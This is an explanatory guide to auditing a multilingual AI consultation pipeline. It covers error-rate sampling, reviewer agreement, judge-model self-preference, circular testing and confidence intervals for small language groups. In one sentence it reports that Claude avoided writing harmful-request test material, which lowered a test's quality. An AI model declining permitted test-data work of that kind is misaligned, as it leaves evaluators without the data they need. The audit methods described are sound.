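A round-trip check or judge model can direct reviewers to the statements most likely to be wrong, but this targeted sample greatly exaggerates how common errors are. To estimate the error rate, reviewers also need to read a random sample.

Suppose software flags 60 of the 400 Spanish statements. Reviewers read all 60 and a random 50 of the other 340:

| Group | Statements | Reviewed | Errors found |
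|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 60 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 340 | 50 | 3 |

Simply adding the groups together gives 27 errors in 110 statements, or 24.5%. But flagged statements make up more than half of the sample and only 15% of the consultation. The auditor has to weight each group by its real size:

error rate = (60 ÷ 400) × (24 ÷ 60) + (340 ÷ 400) × (3 ÷ 50) ≈ 11.1%

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the three errors among the unflagged statements. The 95% confidence interval for that group's error rate runs from about 1% to 17%, so the overall rate could plausibly be between 7% and 20%. Reading more unflagged statements would narrow the range.

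Weighting works only if the auditor knows each statement's chance of selection. Statements that reviewers pick because they look interesting can illustrate faults but can't be used in the calculation. This problem doesn't arise for Swahili and Tagalog if reviewers read every statement. The ministry should also have reviewers check a random sample of the English statements, which aren't translated but can still be mislabeled, because the audit needs an English error rate for comparison.

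NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the network of institutes that ran the two exercises, recommends checking a judge model against human judgments on a representative sample. It also suggests prediction-powered inference, which uses such a sample to correct the judge's results. In its simplest form:

corrected rate = judge's rate for all statements + (reviewers' rate − judge's rate in the random sample)

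If the judge finds faults in 5% of all the English statements, and in a random sample of 150 it finds faults in 4% while reviewers find them in 6%, the corrected rate is 5% + 2% = 7%. The corrected rate is more precise than an estimate from the reviewers' sample alone only if the judge's verdicts follow the reviewers' fairly closely. They may do so in English but not in Tagalog, so each language needs its own correction.

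### Measuring agreement

Two raters can agree often just because most outputs are fine. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) ÷ (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of items on which the raters agree, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

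The Japanese results from the first joint exercise provide a real example. The table covers one model's answers to 400 prompts.

| | Annotators: acceptable | Annotators: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: acceptable | 319 | 40 |
| Judge: unacceptable | 0 | 41 |

The judge and the annotators agreed on 360 of the 400 answers, so *p*<sub>o</sub> is 0.90. The judge accepted 89.75% of the answers and the annotators 79.75%, which gives:

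*p*<sub>e</sub> = 0.8975 × 0.7975 + 0.1025 × 0.2025 ≈ 0.737

κ = (0.900 − 0.737) ÷ (1 − 0.737) ≈ 0.62

Agreement on the second model's answers was higher, at 95%, but kappa was lower, at 0.52. The annotators rejected only 30 of those answers, so a judge that accepted every answer would have agreed with them 92.5% of the time.

The Japanese team thought the judge showed promise for screening because it never rejected an answer that people accepted. But of the answers that people rejected, it accepted 40 of 81 from the first model and 19 of 30 from the second. If the ministry's reviewers read only the answers such a judge flagged, they would miss about half or more of the faults.

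Agreement also depends on how fine the labels are. The Japanese annotators divided acceptable answers into refusals and other answers. When all three labels are used, agreement for the first model falls from 90% to 69%. Similarly, the ministry's reviewers may agree about position but not about strength, so the auditor should calculate kappa for each question on the form.

A high kappa between two independent reviewers shows that other people with similar backgrounds would probably reach similar verdicts, but those verdicts may still be wrong. Two city dwellers, for example, might both miss a rural expression for refusal and agree perfectly. A low kappa may mean that the instructions are vague, one reviewer is careless or the statements are ambiguous. The auditor has to read the disputed cases to find out which.

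### Settling disagreements

After both reviewers have submitted their forms, a third speaker can examine the statements they disagree on. This person should see both sets of reasons but not who gave them. If the dispute is about a regional word, the auditor should ask someone from that region instead of taking a vote.

Some disagreements between reviewers have no correct answer. The Korean team suggested replacing yes-or-no labels with several grades because borderline answers caused so much disagreement. In a consultation, the final verdict on a statement can be that speakers read it differently. The auditor should also keep the reviewers' original answers. If one reviewer found errors in 8% of the statements and the other in 14%, reporting only a settled rate of 11% would overstate the certainty.

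### Cost, bias and bilingual readers

The workload is manageable for the ministry. If two reviewers check each of 110 Spanish, 150 Swahili, 50 Tagalog and 150 English statements, they will complete 920 reviews. At five minutes each, that is about 77 hours of work, plus time for training and disputes. Reviewing 70 languages this way would be much harder, and an organisation with a smaller budget might thoroughly review only a few languages each time, choosing those with the weakest automatic results. It should then state that it has no human estimate of the error rate for the other languages.

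In a small language community, reviewers may be scarce and may know the participants. A reviewer could recognise one of the 50 Tagalog speakers from a story about a particular clinic, even without a name. Recruiting reviewers from another town protects privacy, but they may lack some local knowledge.

Reviewers can also share a bias. If every Swahili reviewer works for the ministry, they may all read criticism as milder than the writers intended, and the audit will miss this because the reviewers agree with each other. In a consultation across a conflict, like the one with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, the auditor needs reviewers from each side and should report whether their verdicts differ by side. Otherwise, a third reviewer from either side could decide every dispute in that side's favour.

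Bilingual reviewers may be younger or better educated than participants who speak only Swahili, and more used to official English. They may also not notice when a translation is unclear, because they have read the original and know what it should say. One remedy is to have a person who speaks only Swahili explain aloud what the participant meant, and a person who reads only English explain what the output says. A bilingual reviewer then compares the two explanations. This takes too long for every statement but would be feasible for a few dozen.

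### Asking the participants

Participants can check the finished output as well as a back-translation of their answer. The ministry could send each participant a restatement of their view and the relevant part of the summary, both in their own language. It should then ask specifically whether anything important is missing, whether their position is on the right side of the issue, whether it is as strong as they meant, and whether anyone else's opinion is mixed in. If it only asks whether the text is accurate, people who dislike the consultation's outcome may reject an accurate account of their own view.

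Not everyone will reply. Suppose 20 of the 50 Tagalog speakers answer and 18 of them say that the output represents them. That is 90% of the replies, but the share among all 50 could be anywhere from 36% to 96%. People whose statements the pipeline dropped may also be the least likely to hear from the ministry, so the auditor should contact participants using the original list rather than the processed data.

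To test whether people approve too readily, the auditor can show participants two restatements, one of their own comment and one of a similar comment by someone else, and ask which is closer to what they meant. Participants who guessed would be right about half the time. If only 11 of 20 people choose their own, the restatements have probably lost most of what made their comments distinctive, even if nearly everyone says they are satisfied.

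Participants who don't read English will judge a translation of the output, so their answers can't replace a bilingual reviewer's check of the English text that officials will read.

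## When one model family writes, processes and grades the test

Native speakers can be expensive and hard to find, so an auditor may instead use a language model to write the Swahili audit items, or translate them from English, and later to grade the pipeline's output. If the pipeline runs on the same model, or on another from the same family (one company's models, usually built in similar ways), the test becomes circular, and a high score may show only that the outputs are consistent with each other.

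### How a misread idiom scores 100%

In an invented example, Swahili speakers in one region say a plan "has found the door" when they want to be rid of it. The phrase is rare in the model's training data, and the model treats it as meaning that the plan is welcome. When an auditor asks the model for ten colloquial statements of support, it uses this idiom in all ten.

| Step | What the model does | What a Swahili speaker would notice |
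|---|---|---|
| Writing | Writes "The clinic plan has found the door" and gives "support" as the correct label | The statement opposes the plan |
| Processing | Translates it as "The clinic plan is welcome" and labels it "support" | The translation and the label are both wrong |
| Grading | Marks the translation and the label as correct | The item should have failed |

All ten items pass, so the pipeline scores 100%. In the real consultation, it would count every opponent who used the phrase as a supporter. Adding more items wouldn't help, because the model would misread those too. A Swahili speaker who wrote the items or graded the output would have exposed the mistake.

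A grader's weaknesses can also make unequal treatment look equal. Suppose the pipeline misreads 5% of the English statements and 16% of the Swahili ones. The grader notices 80% of the English errors but only 25% of the Swahili ones, and never flags a correct output. The audit would report these error rates:

English: 5% × 0.80 = 4%  Swahili: 16% × 0.25 = 4%

### Anthropic's test of Clio

Anthropic built a tool called Clio to summarise people's conversations with Claude and group them by topic, which is close to what a consultation pipeline does. To test it, researchers chose 20 broad topics, such as financial planning. Claude divided these into narrower ones, wrote opening messages in 15 languages and continued the conversations. Clio, which runs on Claude, then summarised and grouped the 19,476 conversations and matched each group to one of the 20 topics, and it was right 94% of the time.

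Claude therefore wrote and processed the test, but the score came from comparing Clio's topics with the ones people had chosen, not from a judge model. Some errors could still cancel out. If Claude wrote a clumsy Georgian message about investments, Clio might recover the intended topic even though a Georgian speaker would find the message confusing.

Anthropic reports accuracy by language, which ranged from 95.4% for English to 92.7% for Georgian, with more than 1,200 conversations in each language. The gap is small, but the error rate for Georgian was about 60% higher than for English (7.3% against 4.6%). Spanish scored 95.0%. The test did not include Swahili or Tagalog.

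These results are good evidence that Clio can sort machine-written messages into broad topics in many languages. They are much weaker evidence that it can identify opinions, because a model can correctly label a message as being about investments and still misclassify whether the writer is for or against them. People who checked 200 of Clio's summaries of real conversations found 96% accurate, but Anthropic doesn't break that figure down by language, so the evidence that Clio works equally well across languages rests on conversations that Claude wrote.

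Circularity doesn't always raise a score. On a second synthetic set, about harmful requests, accuracy fell to 84%. Anthropic thinks this was partly because Claude tended to avoid writing such material, which made the test data worse.

### Test items that suit the model that wrote them

A model may process its own writing more easily than text from other sources. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of Bemba, Luo, Aymara and Kurdish. All three models translated the texts into English, and the model that had written them graded the translations. On average, each model ranked its own translations first.

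The researchers also had an independent scoring program grade the translations, to separate the effect of writing the test from that of grading it. The table shows how many places higher each model ranked on its own test than on the other two models' tests. With three models, a model could gain at most two places.

| Model | Wrote the texts only | Wrote the texts and graded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 | 0.26 |
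| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

The advantage a model gets from writing the test seems to come from repetitive text. In Aymara and Bemba, all three models used a less varied vocabulary than human writers, and 22.3% of Gemini's texts repeated the same phrases many times. Models translated their own repetitive texts better than the other models did. When Xu and colleagues compared the 50 most varied texts from each model with the 50 least varied, the advantage fell from 0.24 to 0.17 places for Gemini and disappeared for Claude.

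Asking a model to write a text and its translation together made the texts even easier. Gemini's error score on its own Bemba texts was 8.5 when it wrote only the Bemba and 2.7 when it also wrote an English version. The other two models' scores fell much less. An auditor who asks a model to write both halves of a parallel pair also risks getting easier texts.

The models had a much smaller advantage when they wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara. Circular testing could therefore raise the ministry's Swahili score more than its English score and hide a real gap. The effect may be smaller for Swahili than for Bemba, since models have more Swahili text to learn from. In Kurdish, which Xu and colleagues describe as the best resourced of the four languages, Gemini had no advantage on its own test.

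### A preference for familiar writing

When a model grades summaries or other prose, it may favour writing that resembles its own. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested this with four families of open models. A large model from each family chose between answers that smaller models had written, so no judge graded its own text. For each family, the researchers calculated:

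family preference = support from the same-family judge − average support from the other judges

Support is the share of comparisons that a model family's answers won, with ties counting as half. Gemma's answers got 54.3% support from the Gemma judge and 45.9% from the other judges, a preference of 8.4 percentage points. Llama had the smallest preference, at 3.4 points.

It is important to compare different judges on the same answers, because the simpler method of comparing one judge's scores for its own family and other families confuses bias with quality. By the simpler method, the Qwen judge seemed to have a bias of 16 points, mostly because Qwen's answers were the best. Comparing judges on the same answers gave a bias of 7.6 points.

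Familiarity probably explains much of the preference. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to the judge, per token, as other text, and adjusting for predictability reduced the measured effect by 61%. Familiarity would also explain why hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer barely reduces the bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias.

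Not every judge favours its own model family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own. The order in which a judge sees the answers can matter more than which model wrote them. Awuni and colleagues found that swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons.

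For the ministry, this bias mainly affects the grading of summaries, because ordinary software can check a label such as "oppose" against the agreed answer without a judge model.

### Whether the grader can read the language

A model may give plausible grades in a language it handles very poorly. According to *JuICE* (2026), an earlier benchmark found that judge models often default to middling scores in languages with little training data. With such a grader, the ministry's good and bad Swahili summaries would all look acceptable.

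Two studies tested judges by deliberately damaging texts. KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, took ten texts in each of four languages, made changes such as cutting sentences or altering numbers, and had a small Qwen model choose between the original and the damaged version. Chang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators*, planted errors such as negations and wrong names in titles and summaries in seven languages. Most of the ten models they tested were more sensitive to the errors in English, French and German than in Bengali, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu. They also compared the models' scores with human scores in a separate test.

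Two other studies found smaller differences between languages. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) used GPT-5 mini to choose the more helpful of two answers. One native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese then judged about 100 of the same pairs without seeing the model's choices. In *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), GPT-4o rated the safety of 60,000 answers in 12 South Asian languages, and bilingual annotators checked 3,000 of them.

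| Study | Judge model | Measure | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KC | Qwen2.5 7B | Share of correct choices | Hindi 0.84 | Swahili 0.66 |
| Chang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | Correlation with people | English 0.71 | Telugu 0.49 |
| Chang and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Correlation with people | English 0.77 | Telugu 0.67 |
| Yoon and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | Kappa with people | English 0.66 | Korean 0.63 |
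| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | GPT-4o | Kappa with people | Hindi 0.69 | Nepali 0.57 |

The measures differ, so only scores in the same row are comparable. KC's judge scored 0.82 in English. In Swahili it was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and when the two versions swapped places it made the same choice only 48% of the time. Ten texts are too few for a precise estimate, but this is a poor result, and Swahili is the only language in the table that the ministry needs.

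The results for GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o show that poor grading outside English isn't inevitable. In Hindi, GPT-4o agreed with people about as well as the *IndicSafe* annotators agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.67). But neither study shows how well a judge reads Tagalog. Korean and Chinese are widely used online, and a check with one annotator and 100 pairs per language could easily miss a moderate difference.

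Giving the grader a reference answer doesn't reliably solve the problem. In Chang and colleagues' study, a reference answer slightly improved Llama 3.1 70B's correlation with human judgments in English but lowered it from 0.49 to about 0.21 in Telugu.

Researchers often don't check judge models against human labels in the languages where that check is most needed. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used judge models for multilingual work or for languages with little training data. Fifteen (45%) relied on a single model family. Twenty-three compared the judge with human or other trusted labels, but not always in every language. One paper built a judge for five languages and checked it against people only in English. Another used a judge in 18 languages, including Swahili, and treated its preferences as correct without testing them.

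### Is another vendor's model independent?

The best evidence against worrying about circularity comes from medical translation. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from different companies on translating 22 patient leaflets from English into eight languages, including Spanish and Tagalog. The model that produced each translation also translated it back into English, and then other models did the same. An embedding model scored how similar these back-translations were to the original English, from 0 to 1.

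Using another company's model to translate back lowered the average score by only 0.0009. Scores for Claude's translations fell the most, by 0.011, while scores for two other models' translations rose slightly. If back-translation by the same model had masked translation errors, the scores should have fallen more.

This makes it less likely that a round-trip check depends on which model translates back. But people wrote the leaflets and none of the four models graded the results, so the study tested only the processing step. Anyaegbuna and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity scores could also have missed reversed meanings. The leaflets were formal and the models translated them out of English, whereas the ministry translates informal comments into English.

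The scores would also barely change if models from different companies repaired the same errors. A comparison with professional translations gives some reason to suspect that this happened. The round trip showed no significant difference between languages with much and little online text, but the models' translations matched the professional ones less well in Tagalog and Haitian Creole (0.837 on COMET) than in the four languages with the most online text (0.879). COMET scores may not be comparable across languages, and a text can have several good translations, so the gap doesn't prove that the Tagalog was worse.

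More direct evidence comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which tested nine models from seven families on whether one English sentence follows from another. If *r* is the average correlation between the errors of *k* judges, then:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With *r* = 0.391, nine judges give as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected from independent judges. Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and people disagreed about many items. Adding more judges doesn't seem to help, since a panel of 32 models in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) still gave only about two effective votes on similar tasks.

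Changing vendors helps a little. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found that judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. By the formula above, two judges from the same family are worth 1.31 votes, and two from different families are worth 1.49.

A likely reason for the shared errors is that companies train their models on much of the same public text. A model from another vendor is therefore at best a partly independent check. The overlap in training text could be greater for Swahili than for English, because there is less Swahili text to choose from, but these studies did not measure that.

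### Breaking the circle

The most effective remedy is to have native speakers write the audit items and agree on the correct labels. A Swahili speaker who used the invented idiom would have labelled it "oppose", and simple software would then have flagged the pipeline's "support" as an error. The ministry can also reuse the items whenever the contractor changes the model. But agreed labels don't cover summaries, which someone still has to grade.

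For summaries, native speakers can grade a random sample in each language. The auditor uses these graded summaries, called anchors, to correct the judge model's results as in the previous section. Anchors contain real pipeline errors, including misunderstandings that nobody thought to test for. They are a weaker safeguard than human-written items with agreed labels because the audit still relies on the judge for everything outside the sample.

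Testing a grader with planted errors takes less human work. Someone adds faults to correct outputs, and the auditor counts how many the grader finds. Anthropic used this method to test a model that checks Clio's output for private information. Models and people added fictional personal details to harmless summaries, and the checker correctly classified 98% of 1,237 altered and unaltered examples.

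The ministry could reverse a position, remove the condition that a doctor has the last word, or change "never" to "preferably not". Suppose the auditor prepares 40 damaged and 40 intact outputs in each language:

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged outputs flagged | 36 of 40 (90%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| Intact outputs flagged | 2 of 40 (5%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |

If the grader then flags 10% of the real outputs in both languages, the pipeline may look equally accurate. Applying the correction used earlier for round-trip checks gives a different result:

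English: (10% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) ≈ 6%  Swahili: (10% − 5%) ÷ (55% − 5%) = 10%

Even 10% may be too low, because real errors are often subtler than planted ones. A person who knows the language should plant the errors or at least check them, because the model under test can't plant errors it fails to recognize, such as a misread idiom. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o write their damaged texts, then reviewed them by hand.

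Using a grader from another family is the weakest remedy, though it is cheap and reduces the preference for familiar writing. Having another vendor's model reword the test items might remove some of the first model's habits, but Xu and colleagues warn that this could introduce the second model's habits. Two graders are most useful when they disagree, because reviewers then know which outputs to read first. Agreement is less informative, since Kohli's nine judges were still wrong about 9% of the time when they all gave the same answer.

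## Reporting errors language by language

Suppose bilingual reviewers check how the ministry's pipeline handled all 2,000 statements. They count an error whenever the pipeline dropped or mislabeled a statement.

| Language | Statements | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,400 | 56 | 4.0% |
| Spanish | 400 | 24 | 6.0% |
| Swahili | 150 | 18 | 12.0% |
| Tagalog | 50 | 4 | 8.0% |
| All | 2,000 | 102 | 5.1% |

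The pipeline got Swahili statements wrong three times as often as English ones, but the overall rate is close to the English rate because 70% of the statements are in English:

0.70 × 4% + 0.20 × 6% + 0.075 × 12% + 0.025 × 8% = 5.1%

The overall error rate can fall while the gap between languages grows. If an update cut English errors to 42 and raised Swahili errors to 27, the overall rate would fall to about 4.9% while the Swahili rate rose to 18%.

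Giving each language equal weight produces an average of 7.5%, which still doesn't show where the errors are. A common measure of inequality, the Gini coefficient, doesn't solve the problem either. In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) compared seven models on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages, and they point out that the Gini coefficient ignores how good the scores are overall. Even for the model with the lowest Gini, the gap between its best and worst languages averaged about a third of its mean score.

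### How uncertain each rate is

One more error would raise the Tagalog rate by 2 percentage points but the English rate by only 0.07. Confidence intervals show this difference. The textbook interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the observed rate, but it has zero width when the sample contains no errors, which wrongly implies that the pipeline never fails.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested several methods of calculating intervals on 80,000 simulated datasets of 3 to 100 items. With 100 items, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian one did well even on small datasets. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no results from fewer than 100 items. It warns against bootstrap intervals,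 which are calculated by repeatedly resampling the data, because they were usually too narrow.

The Wilson interval contains every true rate that is compatible with the observed one. For an observed rate *p* in *n* statements, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

[*p* + *z*² ÷ 2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)

For the largest and smallest language groups this gives:

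English: (0.0414 ± 0.0104) ÷ 1.0027 = 3.1% to 5.2%

Tagalog: (0.1184 ± 0.0844) ÷ 1.0768 = 3.2% to 18.8%

The Tagalog interval includes both the English rate and the Swahili one. If the pipeline's true error rate for Tagalog were 4%, about 14% of 50-statement samples would contain four or more errors. At the same rate for Swahili, fewer than one in 10,000 samples of 150 statements would contain 18 or more. The ministry therefore has strong evidence that its pipeline handles Swahili worse than English, but only weak evidence about Tagalog.

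### When reviewers find no errors

If the reviewers had found no errors in the 50 Tagalog statements, the true rate could still be well above zero. With a true rate *r*, the chance of 50 correct results in a row is (1 − *r*)<sup>50</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when:

*r* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/50</sup> ≈ 5.8%

A common shortcut, 3 ÷ *n*, gives 6%, so an error-free result for Tagalog would be compatible with a higher error rate than the 4% found for English. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 2%, the auditor needs 149 error-free items, the smallest *n* for which 0.98<sup>*n*</sup> is below 5%. For a limit of 1%, the auditor needs 299, as Kaur (2026) calculates for safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

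Kaur also measures how much a clean result should change an auditor's mind, by comparing how likely that result is under two possible error rates. Fifty error-free statements are about eight times as likely at a true error rate of 4% as at 8%, but only 1.7 times as likely at 1% as at 2%. A clean result is therefore useful evidence against common errors but weak evidence against rare ones.

### Several statements from one person

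These calculations assume that each statement is independent evidence. But suppose the 50 Tagalog statements came from ten people who wrote five each. Someone who mixes Tagalog with English in one statement will probably do so in the others, and the pipeline may misread all five for the same reason.

The within-person correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results are for statements by the same person, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results. With *m* statements per person, the design effect shows how much information the repetition costs:

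design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, so the 50 statements carry as much information as 50 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 28 independent ones. The interval for four errors in 50 widens to roughly 2% to 24%, and even with no errors, the true rate could be as high as about 10%.

Even a tiny correlation within groups matters when the groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions in 14 subjects. The median correlation within subjects was only 0.001, but each subject had about 859 questions, so the design effect was almost 1.9.

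Dividing by the design effect is only a rough correction. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the standard adjustment for grouped items also gave unreliable intervals in small samples, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups was reliable at every sample size. The ministry can avoid the problem by drawing one statement per person for the audit, though this would leave only ten statements here.

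### This consultation or the next one

If reviewers have checked all 50 Tagalog statements and found that the pipeline got four people's statements wrong, the error rate in this consultation is 8%, apart from any mistakes the reviewers made. The interval of 3.2% to 18.8% applies only to how often the pipeline would fail on other statements of the same kind. The ministry needs the error rate to correct its results and the interval to decide whether to use the pipeline again.

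When reviewers check only a sample, the rate for this consultation is uncertain too, but less so than the rate for future ones. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, treat the items under evaluation as a complete population and narrow the intervals when the sample covers much of it. For a simple random sample, the standard error is multiplied by:

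√(1 − statements checked ÷ all statements)

If reviewers check 100 of the 400 Spanish statements, this factor is 0.87. If they check all 400, it is zero.

### The price of more data

Live statements in Tagalog are limited to what people submitted, but the ministry can write more audit items. If the pipeline got 8% of them wrong, the interval would narrow as follows:

| Tagalog items | 95% interval |
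|---|---|
| 50 | 3.2% to 18.8% |
| 200 | 5.0% to 12.6% |
| 800 | 6.3% to 10.1% |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many statements. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true error rates of 4% and 8%, the auditor needs about 550 independent statements in each language. If native speakers spent 15 minutes writing and checking each one, the Tagalog set would take about 138 hours.

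Software can reduce the number of items an auditor has to run. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) measured how differently a hate speech detector performed on comments about different groups. Their method repeatedly picks the comments that would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. It estimated the difference to within 0.02 after 144 queries on average, compared with 5,956 for ordinary stratified sampling. In a second test, on short biographies, the numbers were 340 and 1,748. However, the method assumes every item already has a correct label. It reduces the number of model runs, which are cheap for the ministry, but not the native speakers' work.

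Auditors can also use data from other organisations' consultations. Privacy rules may prevent those organisations from sharing statements, but they can share counts of statements and errors. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* why auditors should add up the counts instead of averaging the rates. If one consultation has 3 errors in 10 Tagalog statements and another has 5 in 90, the average of the two rates is 17.8%, but the pipeline got 8% of the 100 statements wrong.

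The organisations also have to trust each other's counts. In one experiment by Biswas and colleagues, two dishonest auditors among 22 were enough to make an unfair model look fair. The separate counts are still useful because, if Tagalog speakers mostly took part in the consultation with the harder questions, the combined rate would make the pipeline look worse at Tagalog than it is.

### Borrowing from other languages

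A hierarchical model estimates all the error rates together, on the assumption that they are related. A language with few statements then borrows information from the rest, which statisticians call partial pooling. In the standard model that Kawano and colleagues build on, each estimate is a compromise:

pooled estimate = *w* × own rate + (1 − *w*) × common rate

*w* = *s*² ÷ (*s*² + *d*)

Here *s*² is the variance of the true rates between languages, and *d* is the sampling variance of one language's observed rate, *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*. Suppose the true rates have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so *s*² = 0.0016. For Tagalog, *d* = 0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 50 ≈ 0.0015, so *w* is 0.52. The common rate, an average weighted toward the more precise rates, is 7.0%.

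| Language | Own rate | Weight on own rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.0% | 98% | 4.1% |
| Spanish | 6.0% | 92% | 6.1% |
| Swahili | 12.0% | 69% | 10.5% |
| Tagalog | 8.0% | 52% | 7.5% |

The Tagalog estimate hardly changes because it was already near the common rate. If the pipeline had got 10 of the 50 Tagalog statements wrong, the same calculation would lower the observed error rate of 20% to about 12%. That might be a better estimate if the 20% were mostly bad luck, but if the pipeline really were that bad at Tagalog, pooling would hide much of the problem.

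*Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) argues that when groups differ a lot between areas, estimating school test results by borrowing equally from everyone can bias the results of the marginalised groups that differ most from the rest. The ministry should therefore publish the pooled estimates next to the observed rates.

Pooling may not improve the estimates much anyway. Kawano and colleagues estimated a model's accuracy on 34 types of task from about 27 graded questions each. Pooling alone barely reduced the typical error of 8.2 percentage points. The error fell to 5.9 points when they also grouped related tasks and used earlier models' accuracy on each question. Pooling across four languages provides even less information than pooling across 34 tasks, and the ministry has no results from earlier models.

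The formula also assumes that observed rates are normally distributed around the true rate, which is a poor approximation for four errors in 50. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes a beta-binomial model, which uses the counts directly and gives more stable estimates for tasks with few items.

An auditor who pools data across languages has to choose which languages to treat as related. In the study by Uppadhyay and colleagues, average scores rose from 0.42 for languages with the least data to 0.70 for those with the most. The strongest predictor of a language's score was how closely a model's internal representation of it resembled that of English. This suggests that an estimate for Tagalog should draw more on languages with similar amounts of text than on English or languages spoken nearby. But the benchmarks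 tested knowledge and reasoning, so the pattern may differ for labelling opinions.

### Many model grades and a few human ones

In a larger consultation, an auditor may have a judge model grade all the outputs and correct its error rate with a random sample of human grades, as described for native-speaker review. How much precision the judge adds depends on ρ², here the squared correlation between its grades and the human ones. With *n* human grades and *N* outputs in total, Arawjo gives this formula:

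effective human grades = *n* ÷ (1 − ρ² × (1 − *n* ÷ *N*))

If ρ² is 0.4, adding the judge's grades to 150 human grades of the 1,400 English statements gives about the same precision as 233 human grades alone. For the 50 Tagalog statements, adding the judge's grades to 30 human grades gives about the same precision as only 36, because just 20 statements have no human grade. The method therefore helps least in languages with the fewest statements, unless the auditor writes many more for the judge to grade.

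Arawjo recommends at least 30 human grades per group, with 15 as an absolute minimum, and a ρ² of at least 0.4, and advises against using a judge with a ρ² below 0.2. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), by contrast, argues that even modest agreement reduces the number of human reviews needed. Both can be right, because at a ρ² of 0.2 the formula gives a gain of at most 25%, which may not justify the work of setting up and checking a judge. The paper also warns that if a small pilot overestimates the agreement, the auditor will plan too few human reviews.

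The correction is necessary even when a judge agrees closely with human graders. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge had a kappa of 0.81 with human graders, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". About 37% of tests on its uncorrected grades found a difference that didn't exist, instead of the intended 5%.

A judge's bias can also hide a real difference. In a demonstration with synthetic data, a judge that favoured long answers rated two versions of a writing tool as equally good. Adding human grades for 15 items per version showed that the version with shorter answers was about 1.4 points better on a 25-point scale.

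If the judge agrees with every human grade in the sample, the correction treats the judge as perfect, but 30 grades are too few to establish that. Arawjo suggests adding two invented disagreements per group, one in each direction, and disclosing the addition.

Asking the same judge repeatedly adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* reports a 2025 test in which ten ratings of an item by one model carried as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings.

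### A reporting table

The ministry's main table could look like this. "Towards the plan" means the pipeline made a statement look more favourable than it was, for example by changing "oppose" to "unclear".

| Declared language | Statements | Errors | Rate (95% interval) | Dropped | Towards the plan | Away from the plan | Reviewers (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,400 | 56 | 4.0% (3.1–5.2) | 8 | 25 | 23 | 6 (0.74) |
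| Spanish | 400 | 24 | 6.0% (4.1–8.8) | 3 | 12 | 9 | 4 (0.71) |
| Swahili | 150 | 18 | 12.0% (7.7–18.2) | 4 | 12 | 2 | 3 (0.66) |
| Tagalog | 50 | 4 | 8.0% (3.2–18.8) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 (0.58) |
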